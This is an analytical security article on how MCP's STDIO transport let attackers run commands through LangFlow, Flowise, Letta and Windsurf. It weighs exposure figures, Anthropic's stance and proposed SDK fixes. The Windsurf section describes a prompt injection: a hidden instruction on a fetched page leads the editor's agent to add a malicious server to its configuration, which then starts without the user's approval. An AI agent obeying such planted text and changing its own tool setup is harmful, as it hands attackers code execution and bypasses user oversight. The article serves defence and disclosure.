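Over the STDIO transport, a client can exchange messages with a program only while it is running, so the client can't use messages to confirm that it has the right program before starting it. Checking the program's replies afterwards proves little, because a hostile program can respond like a normal MCP server and still steal files. A useful check has to happen before the program starts and cover the configuration entry, including the program, its arguments and who supplied them.

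OX calls the problem command injection, but it differs from the flaw in mcp-remote. Code published by the security company Cantina shows that the TypeScript SDK already uses the safer method from the `wordcount` example, but that method gives no protection when the attacker chooses the program.

Whether this is a flaw depends on who can write the configuration. A developer who puts a fixed program name in the code, or a user who edits their own Claude Desktop settings, could already run that program without MCP. The danger arises when an application lets another source fill in the fields, such as a website visitor or a model that has just processed a malicious page. OX Security makes the same distinction in its code examples, labeling a fixed program "intended behavior" and a command taken from user input "bad practice".

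### Four ways to change the configuration

LangFlow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows. Its settings page lets users add a local MCP server by entering a program and its arguments. By default, LangFlow gave every visitor a logged-in session, so anyone who could reach the page could add an entry. LangFlow passed the entry to the Python SDK, which started the program on the machine hosting LangFlow. LangFlow is meant for local use, but OX Security found more than 915 copies on the public internet.

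The developers of Flowise, another agent-building tool, had tried to prevent this by allowing only certain programs and removing special characters from the input. But the allowed programs included `npx`, which has an option that runs a command supplied as an argument, and OX Security used that option to run its own command (CVE-2026-40933). The agent framework Upsonic had the same weakness, and its developers responded by adding a warning, according to OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*.

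Letta, a platform for agents that keep memories between conversations, offered only remote connections in its web interface, but its server also accepted the STDIO type. OX's researchers logged in, changed the connection type in a request from their browser and ran a command on Letta's production servers. Hiding the option gave no protection, because users can alter any request their browser sends. Letta has since patched its official service.

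Windsurf is a code editor with an AI agent that can edit the file listing its MCP servers. An attack using the flaw CVE-2026-30615 starts when a user copies a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website into Windsurf. When Windsurf then requests content from the site, the site returns a different version with a hidden instruction to add a server. The agent adds the server to the file, and Windsurf starts it without asking the user.

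OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although the user has to copy the prompt first. OX found related attacks on Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but these needed the user to approve at least one file change, so the vendors did not consider them vulnerabilities. OX objects that users may approve a change without knowing what it contains.

### Did LangFlow's later updates fix the problem?

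OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026 and received no direct acknowledgement until 18 March. IBM, which handles LangFlow's vulnerability reports, then disclosed a series of related flaws.

The closest match to OX's finding is CVE-2026-7755, which IBM (2026) disclosed on 2 July. By then LangFlow had checks on MCP configurations, but part of its code started programs without applying those checks. An attacker needed an account to exploit the flaw. Version 1.10.1 fixed it but still contained another, CVE-2026-12940, in the same file that OX had named.

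That second flaw involved environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Some of them can make a shell run commands. LangFlow blocked a list of dangerous variables but missed three, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026). An attacker could exploit this without logging in.

LangFlow can also act as an MCP server and offer its workflows as tools to other applications, which gives attackers another route. In its bulletin of 28 October, IBM describes one of the new flaws as remote code execution through "model context protocol tool enumeration", the step in which a client asks for the list of tools. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains how an attacker could combine this with automatic login. The attacker gets an administrator's session without a password, uses the MCP tools to create a workflow containing Python code, and has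 LangFlow run it. Unlike OX's attack, this does not require a new STDIO entry.

But both attacks start with automatic login. According to Trent, earlier fixes made sessions expire sooner, but Langflow still gave one to anyone who asked. Version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off by default on 22 October, more than nine months after OX's report. It is also the only version that fixes the October flaws, as The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reported.

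Neither of the two critical October flaws was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 30 October, and Trent found no publicly confirmed attacks as of early November. A public module for Metasploit, a widely used attack-testing toolkit, can list a vulnerable server's tools without logging in but does not run code.

Criminals do target LangFlow, though. CISA's catalogue already contained six other LangFlow flaws. One of them, CVE-2026-9198, also involves automatic login, and attackers were exploiting it by August, according to Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026). *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw in September. These cases make attacks through the STDIO settings plausible, but they are not evidence that anyone has carried one out.

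### How many systems are vulnerable?

OX's strongest evidence is that its researchers ran commands on six live platforms. They told ITPro, for its article *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, that these were official services of real companies with paying customers. OX's advisory also lists 12 CVEs in separate products. Nine of the 11 MCP registries that OX tested accepted a malicious test server, but that is a different problem, because a user who installs a server from a registry has chosen to run it.

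The headline figures are much less certain. OX refers to more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total". According to flyingpenguin, the smaller figure is 7,374 and comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. A Shodan result can show that a server is reachable, but not that a stranger can change its MCP configuration.

The larger figure is about 27 times the smaller one. OX doesn't explain how it arrived at the larger figure in its announcement, technical article or advisory. Shodan can't detect copies running on private networks, so OX must have extrapolated. Without knowing the method, readers can't judge the result, so it is best read as an upper limit.

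The figure of 150 million counts downloads. OX Security attributes it to the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs, but flyingpenguin breaks it down into 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These add up to 152 million, so the total seems to come from one SDK and two projects that depend on it. It probably counts some installations twice, since installing a project usually downloads the packages it depends on. It also includes every application with a fixed, safe configuration.

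### Who should check the command?

In a reply to OX quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic said that starting a program is an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". OX says Anthropic also considers checking the input to be the developer's job.

There is a good case for this position. A client that uses the STDIO transport has to start a program, and the SDK receives only the program's name and arguments, so it can't check whether they came from the developer or a stranger. The general functions for starting programs in programming languages work the same way. Installing a software package carries a similar risk, because the package can run code with the user's permissions, and package managers leave users to decide which packages to trust.

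The maintainers have also been open about the risk. Their meeting notes from 31 March 2026, which Cantina quotes, include the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." LangChain and FastMCP, whose libraries pass configurations to the SDK, gave OX much the same answer as Anthropic. Anthropic fixed MCP Inspector, which OX counts as another example of the problem, by using a session token to keep strangers out, and did not have to change the SDKs.

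OX's best argument is that many developers made the same mistake. A developer may see the SDK's `StdioServerParameters` as ordinary connection settings and not realise that letting users fill them in is like giving them a command line. The code contains no warning about this. OX found the mistake in products from many teams, and other researchers independently reported similar flaws in LibreChat and WeKnora. One change to the SDKs could reach all of these projects, whereas fixing them separately depends on each maintainer. When OX published its summary of ten CVEs, it listed only three as patched.

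SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* accepts part of each argument. It notes that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, which shows that developers can make MCP safe, but it considers OX's many successful attacks a sign that they often fail to do so.

### Would OX's proposals have stopped the attacks?

OX suggested several changes to the SDKs. One was an allowlist that blocks high-risk programs by default. A stricter version would let users choose only from entries the developer had prepared. Another was a setting, with a name such as `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, that developers would have to turn on before accepting arbitrary commands.

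The table below assumes that each application uses an SDK with the proposed change.

| Case | Allowlist of program names | Fixed list of complete entries | Explicit "unsafe" setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | Fails if the list includes `npx` | Stops it | Stops it only if the developers give up user-defined local servers |
| Flowise | Fails, as OX's bypass showed | Stops it | Unlikely to help, since the developers already knew the risk |
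| Letta | Fails if the list includes `npx` | Stops it | Probably stops it, since the hosted service did not offer local servers |
| Windsurf | Fails if the list includes `npx` | Stops it if the agent can't edit the list | Unlikely to help, since users need to add their own servers |

An allowlist of program names is the weakest defense. Flowise had one, and OX bypassed it with an `npx` option. Blocking that option would not be enough, because an attacker could publish a malicious package for `npx` to run. Removing `npx` from the list would break many ordinary configurations, including the one in the official tutorial for Claude Desktop.

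A fixed list of complete entries works much better because it covers the arguments as well as the program. Cantina recommends a similar design, in which users choose an approved server and the application looks up the command. This suits a company that wants its staff to use a few known servers. But users of a general-purpose host could not add servers that the host's developer had not approved, and being able to add them is a large part of MCP's appeal.

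The "unsafe" setting would block fewer attacks, but it would require very little work from developers. They would see the warning while writing the risky code, and reviewers could search for the setting. The warning might have prompted LangFlow's developers to require a login. Anthropic argues that the SDK can't judge a command, which is a good reason not to impose an allowlist but doesn't justify omitting a warning.

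Each application could also have stopped the attack on it without any change to MCP. LangFlow needed to require a login, and Letta's server needed to reject the STDIO type. Windsurf could stop its agent from changing the MCP configuration without approval, as Cursor did after a similar flaw. Flowise is harder to protect because its users are supposed to add servers, but it could offer a fixed list or run each server in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but points out that attackers could still use the machine's computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

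So the vulnerabilities in these four cases were in the applications, and calling all of MCP vulnerable overstates OX's findings. But the SDKs made it easy to miss a dangerous mistake.

### Local servers in the July 2026 specification

Anthropic's visible response to OX was to change its documentation. After OX's first report, it updated its security policy to recommend using STDIO adapters "with caution", according to SecurityWeek and flyingpenguin.

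The current summary in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains more specifically that a malicious local server can already run any code because the client has started it, and that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run local servers with fewer permissions has to enforce that separately. This clearly answers complaints about a hostile server, but it does not directly address OX's scenario, in which a stranger chooses which program runs as the server.

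The specification dated 28 July 2026 did not change how local servers start. In Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client still launches the server as a subprocess, with no allowlist or required check beforehand. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no revisions to this process. Anthropic no longer makes these decisions alone. The maintainers who spoke at an April summit came from AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026).

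Model Context Protocol's official *Security Best Practices* sets rules for "one-click" installation, in which a link or button adds a server. The client must show the full command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. The guidance also recommends running local servers in a sandbox. The approval rule is older than OX's research. It comes from a July 2025 proposal, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), which acknowledged that users might still approve a malicious command.

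An approval step like this could have stopped the Windsurf attack if it also covered changes made by the agent. It would not have protected LangFlow, Flowise or Letta, where the attacker adds the server and would also approve it. For software that starts servers on behalf of a separate web interface, the guidance recommends, but does not require, sandboxes, logging and extra authorisation for dangerous commands.
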